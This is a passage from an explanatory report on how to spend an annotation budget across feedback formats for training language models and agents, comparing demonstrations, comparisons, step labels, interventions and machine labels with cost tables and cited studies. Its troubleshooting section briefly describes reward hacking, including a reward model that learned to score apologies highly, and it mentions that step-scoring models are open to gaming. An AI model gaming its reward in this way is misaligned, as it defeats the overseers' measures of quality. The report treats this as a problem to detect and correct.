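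Carefully selecting samples for feedback may not help. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a cheap model scored samples in place of an expert judge and received occasional expert feedback to keep it accurate. The researchers' method of selecting samples for that feedback didn't make the model's scores agree better with the expert's. But Melikidze and colleagues found large differences between ways of choosing pairs, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the training method.

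Personalisation is closer to the robot experiments, because one person answers a few questions and the system can update after each reply. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) use probabilistic reasoning to guide which questions a language model asks users about their preferences. Such a system could also ask for a short writing sample when it estimates that a sample would be more informative than another question.

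## Feedback on agents that act over many steps

An annotator can compare two short chat answers in a few minutes. But an agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, such as opening files, editing code and running tests, and a person may need an hour or more to demonstrate the same fix. Long tasks make every kind of feedback more expensive, though not by the same factor. They also raise new questions, such as whether to judge each step or only the result, and which environments to collect feedback in.

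### Annotator minutes for a one-hour task

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a software task, and an agent attempts it in 40 steps. Reading an attempt closely takes 15 minutes, and testing the finished program takes 5. Marking a step right or wrong adds half a minute to the reading, and correcting one mistake adds 5 minutes. All of these times are assumed.

| Feedback | Minutes | What 100 hours buys |
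|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 60 | 100 demonstrations |
| Comparison, reading both attempts | 30 | 200 comparisons |
| Comparison, testing both programs | 10 | 600 comparisons |
| Pass-or-fail verdict on one attempt | 5 | 1,200 verdicts |
| Verdict on every step of one attempt | 35 | 171 attempts, with 6,840 step verdicts |
| Correction of one mistake | 20 | 300 corrections |

A demonstration takes twice as long as a comparison if annotators read both attempts, and six times as long if they only test the programs. With the invented error values from the two-term model, comparisons would overtake demonstrations after about 53 hours of annotation with reading, and after about 9 hours with testing. The 9-hour figure holds only if testing reveals as much as reading. Often it won't, since a program can pass its tests and still have a password written into the code.

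A longer task doesn't necessarily change the price ratio. For an eight-hour task, a demonstration would take 480 minutes. If reading also took eight times as long, a full comparison would take 240 minutes, and the ratio would still be 2:1. If annotators could instead test each program in 5 minutes, a comparison would take 10 minutes. The ratio would then be 48:1, and comparisons would be better at every budget in the two-term example. The ratio therefore depends mostly on whether annotators can judge an attempt without reading it. In the one-hour task, if the agent's code were so hard to follow that reading an attempt took 30 minutes, a comparison would take as long as a demonstration.

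### Judging each step or only the result

A pass-or-fail verdict is cheap, but it doesn't show which of the 40 steps caused a failure. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much this matters for an agent that learns from a fixed set of attempts. Each of $H$ steps earns between 0 and 1 point, and an outcome label gives only a noisy total. To come within $\varepsilon$ points of the best policy, the number of labelled attempts must be of order

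$$n_{\text{outcome}} \sim \frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad n_{\text{step}} \gtrsim \frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

when the labels give the reward of every step. The step figure is an earlier lower bound that they cite, so outcome labels need at most about $H$ times as many attempts, ignoring constants. The extra factor comes purely from adding the rewards together. It appears even in a task with two actions per step and no randomness in what the actions do.

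For the 40-step software task, learning from outcome labels might take 40 times as many attempts as learning from step labels. If an outcome label takes 5 minutes and marking every step of an attempt takes 35, annotators would spend 200 minutes on outcome labels for every 35 minutes on step labels. Both methods would use the same number of labels, because each fully marked attempt contains 40. In this theory, enough outcome labels can bring the error as close to zero as desired, provided the learner can represent the true rewards, so a larger budget alone gives no reason to switch to step labels.

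*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already challenged the view that outcome labels are inherently much harder to learn from than step labels. It proves that a learner can convert total rewards into step rewards with some added error, which depends on how well the attempts cover the situations and actions that matter.

The form of the label also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), an annotator judges each of $m$ equal segments of an attempt. With yes-or-no labels, the bounds on the agent's total loss of reward contain the factor

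$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. If $H\,r_{\max}$ is 8, this factor is about 55 for a single verdict on the whole attempt and 2.7 for verdicts on four segments. A likely reason is that when totals are high, annotators say yes to nearly everything, so their answers barely separate a good attempt from a slightly better one. If annotators instead give each segment a numerical score, dividing the attempt makes little difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence for yes-or-no labels in larger problems, where the learner has to generalise across situations.

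The gap is widest when a single wrong step ruins the whole attempt. For such tasks, Ren and Xie prove that a learner with $n$ outcome labels can fall short of the best success rate by at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

With 20 steps, getting this shortfall below one eighth takes more than 262,000 attempts. If each step has one right and one wrong option, a single attempt with every step marked right or wrong would reveal all 20 right options. Xu and colleagues found the same exponential saving for critiques that locate the first mistake. Software agents rarely face a case this extreme, because they can often recover from a wrong step. The result matters most for long tasks that an agent almost never completes.

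### Step labels for agents that use tools

In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared step labels with outcome labels on questions that require a chain of tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They trained separate reward models on each kind of label, using 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the data. Each reward model then picked the best of 30 attempts by a Llama 3.1 8B agent. GPT-4o supplied the training labels, and people checked the 485 test questions and their answers.

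Reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every data size. With all the data, the step-trained model picked a correct answer 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome-trained model. When the attempts came from an agent already fine-tuned on good examples, the figures were 60.25% and about 49%. On the original agent's attempts, the step-trained model also improved more with extra data, so there was no sign that outcome labels would catch up.

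The size of the lead depended on details that a team would have to get right. The table shows accuracy on the fine-tuned agent's attempts with four kinds of step label.

| What each label covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A whole step, including the tool's output | 60.25% |
| A whole step, without the output | 55.43% |
| Each part of a step, including the output | 49.48% |
| Each part of a step, without the output | 45.70% |

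The finest labels were therefore no better than outcome labels. Nath and colleagues also had to combine the step scores into one score per attempt. Using the highest step score gave 60.25%, but the average gave 25.74% and the lowest 23.68%, because both penalised attempts that recovered from a mistake. The highest score usually belonged to a late step, so using it was close to judging the outcome. They appear to have chosen these settings on the same questions they report results for, which would make the lead look larger than it is.

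They also gave both methods the same number of questions, not the same number of labels or minutes. Human annotators would have taken longer to mark the steps. A compromise is to label only every few steps, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines formally. In the software example, marking every fourth step would take 20 minutes instead of 35. Labeling can't take less than 15 minutes, because the annotator still has to read the attempt.

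Step labels carry another risk once an agent trains against them. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model that scores steps can be biased and open to reward hacking, while a reliable check of the final answer is hard to game. *ToolComp* doesn't test how much these weaknesses matter, because picking the best of 30 finished attempts does little to exploit them.

### Stepping in during an attempt

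A person can also watch the agent work and take over when it goes wrong. The main argument for this in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that operates computers and plays games, is that people who demonstrate a task don't make the agent's mistakes, so an agent trained only on demonstrations never learns to recover from them. Annotators therefore worked with the agent during its own attempts, as the latest model proposed each action. The developers periodically replaced that model so that new data would target the agent's current weaknesses.

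However, people who step in don't always choose well. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 recorded moments of human intervention and found that people's actions were further from optimal than those in human demonstrations. In the same situations, the fully trained agent preferred different actions with higher expected reward. An agent that copied the interventions exactly would inherit their errors, much as a model trained with SFT on incomplete edits does. *Q-OIL* instead uses the interventions to suggest what the agent should explore.

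*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) presents a method meant to learn more from each intervention. The method predicts the situations the agent was heading for and turns the person's choice into preferences that apply there too. In simulation, this reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but the method assumes that the person always knows and performs the right action.

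The best comparison with demonstrations in this group is older and uses a small neural network instead of a modern language model. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), people played a card-collecting game with an agent that followed their typed instructions, and they could press a button to rate it good or bad as it moved. In the main experiment, 46,573 instructions over 11 rounds cost $15,944, or about 34 cents each. The agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and about a fifth of that gain came from people adapting to the agent.

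In a separate experiment, they trained one agent on button presses and another on additional demonstrations from the same number of games. The two performed about equally well over three rounds. A demonstration game needs two people, one to give instructions and one to follow them, while a feedback game needs only one. If the games take equally long, button presses achieve about the same performance with half the working hours, which makes them the better choice at every budget tested.

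The number of initial demonstrations still mattered. An agent that started with 2,114 demonstrated instructions instead of 8,790 was right only 34.8% of the time in the first round, and users rated only 2% of its games in that round positively. By the fifth round it was right 64.2% of the time, still below the 70.6% where the others had started. A team that relies on free feedback from users may therefore need to pay for demonstrations until the agent is good enough for people to keep using it.

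### Changing the scene instead of the robot

When a person corrects an agent's movements, the reason can be unclear. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. Since only the laptop's position changes, the correction must be about the laptop.

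They varied the number of corrections and ran five random seeds for each number. When the cup was next to the laptop, none of their models learned from robot corrections that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned it from scene edits. When the laptop stood alone, all the models eventually learned from robot corrections to avoid it. In the two-term model, the cup raised the error floor for robot corrections. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and did not measure how long either kind took.

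### What one environment cannot reveal

Moving the laptop in effect creates a new environment, and Larian and colleagues prove that new environments can be necessary. Suppose two environments, $M_1$ and $M_2$, have the same features and the same true reward weights $w^*$. Let $V_k$ be the span of all differences in feature counts, $\Delta\Phi$, between two trajectories in $M_k$. Feedback in $M_k$ gives information about the reward only along directions in $V_k$. If $V_2$ contains a direction outside $V_1$, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from $M_1$ but conflict with feedback from $M_2$.

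To construct such weights, they take a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to everything in $V_1$ but not to everything in $V_2$, and set $\tilde w = w^* + \varepsilon u$. For any two trajectories in $M_1$,

$$\tilde w^\top\Delta\Phi = w^{*\top}\Delta\Phi + \varepsilon\,u^\top\Delta\Phi = w^{*\top}\Delta\Phi,$$

so every verdict stays the same. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, at least one verdict in $M_2$ reverses.

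For example, suppose each white step is worth −1, each grey step −4 and each lava step −10. If the first grid has no lava, an agent could finish training there with a lava weight of +10 and still agree with every human judgement. In a second grid, the agent might choose between six white steps and a shortcut of three white steps and one lava step. The true totals are −6 and −13, but the agent would score the shortcut at +7 and take it. The same problem would arise if every route in the first grid crossed exactly one lava cell, because the lava weight would add the same amount to every route's total.

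In the first environment, this ambiguity sets a minimum error that no kind of feedback can get below. A coding agent could have the same problem with deleting files if it only gets feedback in disposable test projects where deletion never makes a difference.

### Choosing environments first and questions second

Larian and colleagues propose a method called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It first lists every distinct inequality that any possible piece of feedback could add in any training environment. It then works in two stages:

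1. Pick the environment that can supply the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
2. Within those environments, pick the question that adds the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until the questions cover the list.

Suppose there are six inequalities. Environment A can supply inequalities 1 to 4, B can supply 3 to 5, and C can supply 5 and 6. HSCOT picks A and then C, and makes no queries in B.

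The order suits a team for which each new environment is expensive to set up, since otherwise saving one isn't worth many extra questions. HSCOT also requires a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it shows what well-chosen feedback could achieve but not how to find it. A team using comparisons could still adapt the first stage, because how two trajectories can differ doesn't depend on which one people prefer.

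The experiments used two domains with 50 environments each, 40 for teaching and 10 held out for testing. One domain consisted of six-by-six grids. The other consisted of grids with lava, where the reward depended on the distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and the number of steps. The researchers compared HSCOT with the same number of questions drawn at random across environments, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. They measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by acting on the reward it learned.

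In the plain grids, HSCOT had no regret on the held-out environments with any of the four kinds of feedback, while asking random questions led to substantial regret. In the lava grids, HSCOT's average regret was near zero, well below that of random questions. A map of all 50 lava grids shows a mean regret of 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with the other kinds of feedback. The table gives the average number of environments each approach used.

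| Feedback | Plain grids, HSCOT | Plain grids, random | Lava grids, HSCOT | Lava grids, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random questions came from slightly more environments and still did worse, so spreading feedback widely isn't enough. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two stages, because the random approach chose both environments and questions at random. Measuring the first stage's contribution would require a test with random environments but well-chosen questions.

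### When emergency stops beat comparisons

With random questions in the lava grids, emergency stops gave lower regret than comparisons, even though stops left the most uncertainty about the reward in the single-environment analysis. Larian and colleagues explain that most stops happened just before the agent entered lava, which mattered most to the reward. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about its effect on the reward.

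If 5% of trajectories touched lava, for instance, only $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of random pairs would contain one that did and one that didn't, or about two pairs in twenty. A team looking for rare but serious failures could therefore waste most of its comparisons unless it first finds trajectories that contain a failure and pairs them with trajectories that don't.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulated control

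Grids are simple enough for researchers to list every inequality. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten harder simulations: six walking or swimming bodies, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Simulated annotators gave ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, *descriptions*, which each score a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. Each kind had 10,000 labels, mostly on segments of up to 50 steps, and the researchers repeated the training with five datasets.

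Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Ordinary comparisons were never clearly the best. Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added errors to the labels. But people might find descriptions hard to give, because each one is about an average of many body positions and movements, which they can't watch.

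The similarity between the learned and true rewards did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. Agents came close to expert performance on the humanoid task even though their learned rewards matched the true reward poorly. On a four-legged task, the learned rewards matched well, but the agents did not come close to expert performance.

Metz and colleagues also varied the number of labels on the six body-control tasks, with three seeds each. Every kind of feedback worked less well with fewer labels, but the drop was relatively small for comparisons and noticeable for ratings and descriptions. Together with the full-budget results, this suggests that descriptions might overtake comparisons as the number of labels grows.

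The sampling used to make the smaller datasets may have exaggerated the drop. A team with 1,000 descriptions would sort all the agent's behaviour into 1,000 broad groups, but the experiment sampled from the 10,000 narrow groups, which left much of the behaviour undescribed. The researchers warn that the sampling may have affected ratings too, and they treat the results as an indication of how stable each kind of feedback is. The results are therefore weak evidence for a crossover.

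There is even less evidence for agents built on language models. *ToolComp* varies both the kind and number of labels, but a machine produced the labels, and step labels performed best at every number tested. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) compares human play with scripted play at several budgets, but both are demonstrations. Neither study tests whether comparisons become more useful than demonstrations as the budget grows, so a team training such an agent can't assume that the figure of about 1,000 examples from chat and mathematics applies to hour-long tasks.

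## Running a pilot before spending the budget

Most published comparisons of feedback formats used short tasks, small models and machine-made labels, so they give a team only a starting guess about its own task. A pilot can test that guess while most of the budget is still unspent. It has five steps:

1. Fix the outcome measure and the test prompts before collecting any labels.
2. Have the same annotators produce a small batch in each format, and give some items to two people.
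3. Record the minutes per label, the share of labels thrown away and how often two people agree. Items with known answers also reveal how noisy each format is.
4. Train on batches of at least three sizes, several times each, and score the untrained model too.
5. Fit a curve to each format's scores, predict the score at the full budget, and compare the predictions along with their error ranges.

The outcome measure should be people's judgement of the trained model's answers, but at $2 per judgement, scoring 24 trained models on 2,048 prompts each would cost about $98,000. Most teams will instead use a language model as the judge and check its judgements against people's. Banerjee and colleagues did this with 50 comparisons per task. Their two annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. The language model agreed with each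 annotator 72 to 76% of the time on helpfulness and 66 to 78% on summaries, so it was about as reliable as a second person. With only 50 comparisons per task, though, each percentage has a standard error of six or seven points.

A pilot needs repeated training runs because random variation can be as large as the difference between formats. Li's two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters, for example, had a standard deviation of 2 points. If that is typical, averaging four runs reduces the standard error to 1 point.

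A free dataset is a poor substitute for the team's own annotators in a pilot. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on SHP, a set of preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and the trained models performed worse than the untrained ones in all three model families. Comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. A team that had tested comparisons only on SHP might have rejected the format because of one bad dataset.

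### Why a tiny pilot favours the early leader

Suppose a team with $300,000 pays $10 per demonstration and $2 per comparison. It tests two plans, one that buys only demonstrations and one that spends half the money on comparisons. The table gives invented percentages of unacceptable answers, each with a standard error of 1 point. The last row comes from fitting $b + a/\sqrt{B}$ to the first three.

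| Money spent | Only demonstrations | Half on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 34% | 40% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 28% | 25% |
| $300,000 (predicted) | 26.5% | 21.3% |

If the team stopped at $1,250, it would choose demonstrations, which lead by six points. If it stopped at $5,000, a fitted curve would predict a 5.2-point lead for the mixture at the full budget, but with a 95% range of about −0.5 to 11 points. With a range that wide, many teams would choose the format that had led so far. Adding the third size narrows the range to between 2 and 8 points. The team should also try another curve. The curve $b + a/B$ also predicts a lead for the mixture, but of only 3 points.

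This pilot requires 2,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, which cost $30,000. Little of that money is wasted, because the final training run can reuse the labels.

Curve fitting can't help if the pilot budget is too small for a format to have much effect. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Llama and Olmo models on human comparisons of summaries, win rates stayed near zero up to $1,000, or 769 pairs, and rose sharply only at $13,000. Any reasonable curve fitted to the cheaper runs would have predicted almost no improvement.

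Medical researchers have measured how poorly small pilots predict the results of full studies. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) tested pilots of 30 people on 64 prediction tasks. Extrapolating the pilot's curve by least squares gave an average error of 0.260 in predicting the full study's accuracy, measured as a rank correlation. Assuming that the full study would match the pilot gave an average error of 0.274, so extrapolating helped very little. A method that had also learned typical curves from other studies reduced the average error to 0.180. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also reports better extrapolation after adding similar outside data. A team should therefore keep the curves from its earlier projects to help it extrapolate from new pilots.

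### Spending $3,000

At the same illustrative prices, $3,000 buys 300 demonstrations or 1,500 comparisons. A training pilot makes no sense at this budget, but $100 would pay for six demonstrations and 20 comparisons, enough to find confusing instructions and roughly estimate how long each task takes.

If the team starts from a base model, it should buy demonstrations. The evidence against buying only comparisons is fairly strong, since Raghavendra et al. and Wang et al. both found that comparisons alone worked poorly, even with far more than 1,500 of them. The evidence that 300 demonstrations work better than a mixture, such as 200 demonstrations and 500 comparisons, is weak because results at this size are noisy.

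An instruct model that already gives well-formed answers may not need general demonstrations. The team should then buy demonstrations only for what the model gets wrong, such as a house style or specialist knowledge. In either case, the team should keep the original model if it scores better than the trained one, because training on a few hundred labels can make a model worse.

### Spending $300,000

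Spending 10% of $300,000 on demonstrations buys 3,000 of them and leaves enough for 135,000 comparisons. Demonstrations then make up only 2.2% of the labels, far below the 25% that Raghavendra and colleagues recommend. The table compares three splits.

| Money for demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Demonstrations as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 2.2% |
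| 25% | 7,500 | 112,500 | 6.3% |
| 62.5% | 18,750 | 56,250 | 25% |

The evidence firmly supports buying some demonstrations first and then many comparisons. The evidence for the exact split is much weaker, because most of the experiments used no more than about 20,000 labels. When Wang and colleagues varied prices, they spent at least 25% of the money on demonstrations, so the 10% split is untested. Still, 3,000 demonstrations is more than the 1,000 that largely fixed the cold-start problem in mathematics.

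Comparisons also have steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on drift from the starting model (Kullback-Leibler divergence). They fitted this law to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. If the drift limit isn't what holds the model back, cutting 135,000 comparisons to 112,500 would lose about 1% of the improvement. The saving would pay for 4,500 more demonstrations, which makes the 25% split a safer default than 10%. The law may not carry over exactly to DPO, because Aouad and colleagues used a reward model to select or reweight answers.

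### When comparisons cost a cent or two

Machine labels can make comparisons plentiful while expert demonstrations stay scarce. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human preference pair costs $1.30 and a machine-made one costs one to two cents. In their pipeline, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the prompts and answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model selected the better answer by majority over 32 votes.

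Most of the benefit from machine data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then it levelled off. Human data overtook machine data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summaries. The test judge was also a language model, which may have favoured machine-made data, and a stronger generator might have raised the level at which machine data stopped helping.

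The team with $3,000 could therefore spend $2,500 on 250 demonstrations and $500 on roughly 25,000 to 50,000 machine comparisons. The team with $300,000 would have much less reason to buy 135,000 human comparisons. It would get more from paying people for expert demonstrations, test judgements and labels on pairs that machines probably mislabel.

Simply pooling human and machine data doesn't work well. Banerjee and colleagues spent 1 to 5% of a $13,000 budget on machine data and the rest on human data. With this mix, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56%, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best machine data. Even a 5% share bought about 33,500 machine pairs, while the other 95% bought about 9,500 human pairs.

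### Sending people the pairs that machines get wrong

Targeted labels do better. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels every pair and a reward model trains on those labels. If the reward model then disagrees with the label it was trained on, or barely agrees, that label is probably wrong. People relabel some of these pairs, and the next reward model trains on their corrections, counted several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable.

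The table gives win rates against a model trained only with SFT. For the two middle rows, people labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All by GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labelling beat full human labelling, perhaps because it also filtered out noisy pairs. Relabelling 7% of 135,000 pairs would cost about $19,000, compared with $270,000 for all of them. However, the human labels came from existing datasets, and people may take longer to label the difficult pairs this method selects. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over labelling everything at once. They suggest using about two batches.

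Other methods also send people only some of the items. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75 to 86% of the gap between using only machine labels and using only true labels. The method favours people whose preferences the machine predicts badly, though the people in its training experiments were simulated. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. It cut annotation costs by 79% while keeping errors within a chosen limit.

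A team can also use a small human-labelled set to correct machine labels in bulk. On pairs that have both labels, it measures how the machine's labels distort training, then subtracts that distortion elsewhere. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that a full correction has an error of at least $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of human labels used in a training update and $S$ is the variation in them that machine labels can't predict. More machine labels can't reduce this. If the machine's bias is $B$, the best strength for the correction is

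$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

and the error falls to $a^*S/n$. With $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, 25 human labels justify only 20% of the correction, which reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.008. With 400 human labels the correction should be 80%, and the error falls only from 0.0025 to 0.002.

Correction helps less when the machine's labels already match people's. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found smaller gains on image preferences where the machine matched people 93% of the time than where it matched them 83%.

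### Errors that machine labels share

Adding more machine judges removes few of these errors, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies were more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were worth only 1.4 votes and erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

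Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity is a poor reason to skip human checks.

Using judges from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost none of that difference among frontier models. Combining frontier models with weaker open ones gave them more independent votes, though three frontier models alone were more accurate on one of their two datasets.

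Some shared errors can be detected without human labels because the models contradict themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these contradictions to get a minimum for the shared error, but the count misses mistakes that the models make consistently. To find those, the team needs a small set of labels that it trusts and keeps out of training.

### Signs that the choice was wrong

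A pilot covers only the early part of the curve, so the team should keep checking as it spends.

If doubling the labels improves held-out accuracy by less than the variation between training runs, the team should pause collecting labels in that format. It should check that the model isn't just in a slow early phase, then read a sample of failures. Demonstrations may help if the model lacks knowledge, and critiques may help if it repeats a fault that comparisons don't identify. If the labels are machine-made, a different generator or some targeted human labels may help more than a larger batch. Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of answers that stop mid-sentence is an easily measured warning sign for machine-made data. For Olmo on helpfulness, that share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell from 88% to 79%. A sharp rise is a reason to run a full evaluation, but a steady share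 doesn't rule out problems.

**If the reward score rises but people don't judge the answers to be better**, the cause is probably reward hacking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The team should go back to the last version that people judged to be better, then collect comparisons on the answers that the reward model overrates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that learns a correction from such comparisons while discouraging changes where the old reward already agreed with people. Retraining on fresh feedback slows reward hacking, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less. Aouad and colleagues' law also suggests a limit on drift that grows with the logarithm of the number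 of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of Kullback-Leibler divergence.

When annotators disagree more on later items, they may be getting careless, or the model's answers may have become harder to tell apart. If the share of people who prefer the better answer falls from 80% to 60%, agreement between two annotators will fall from 68% to 52%, even if they are as careful as before. To find the cause, the team can mix some early items into a later batch. If agreement on those has dropped too, the team should clarify the guidelines and retrain the annotators. If it hasn't, the new items are harder, and the team should choose answers that differ more, allow ties or pay experts to judge them.

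**Old comparisons no longer resemble the model's outputs.** Training can lead a model to lengths, formats and tricks that were rare in the original comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimised model's answers. At the prices above, labelling 200 new pairs to measure that gap costs $400 and gives an accuracy figure with a standard error of about three percentage points. If accuracy has clearly dropped, the team should retrain the reward model on comparisons of current outputs and give the oldest comparisons less weight. The team needs to reserve money for this, and a quarter of the $270,000 comparison budget would pay for 33,750 new comparisons.
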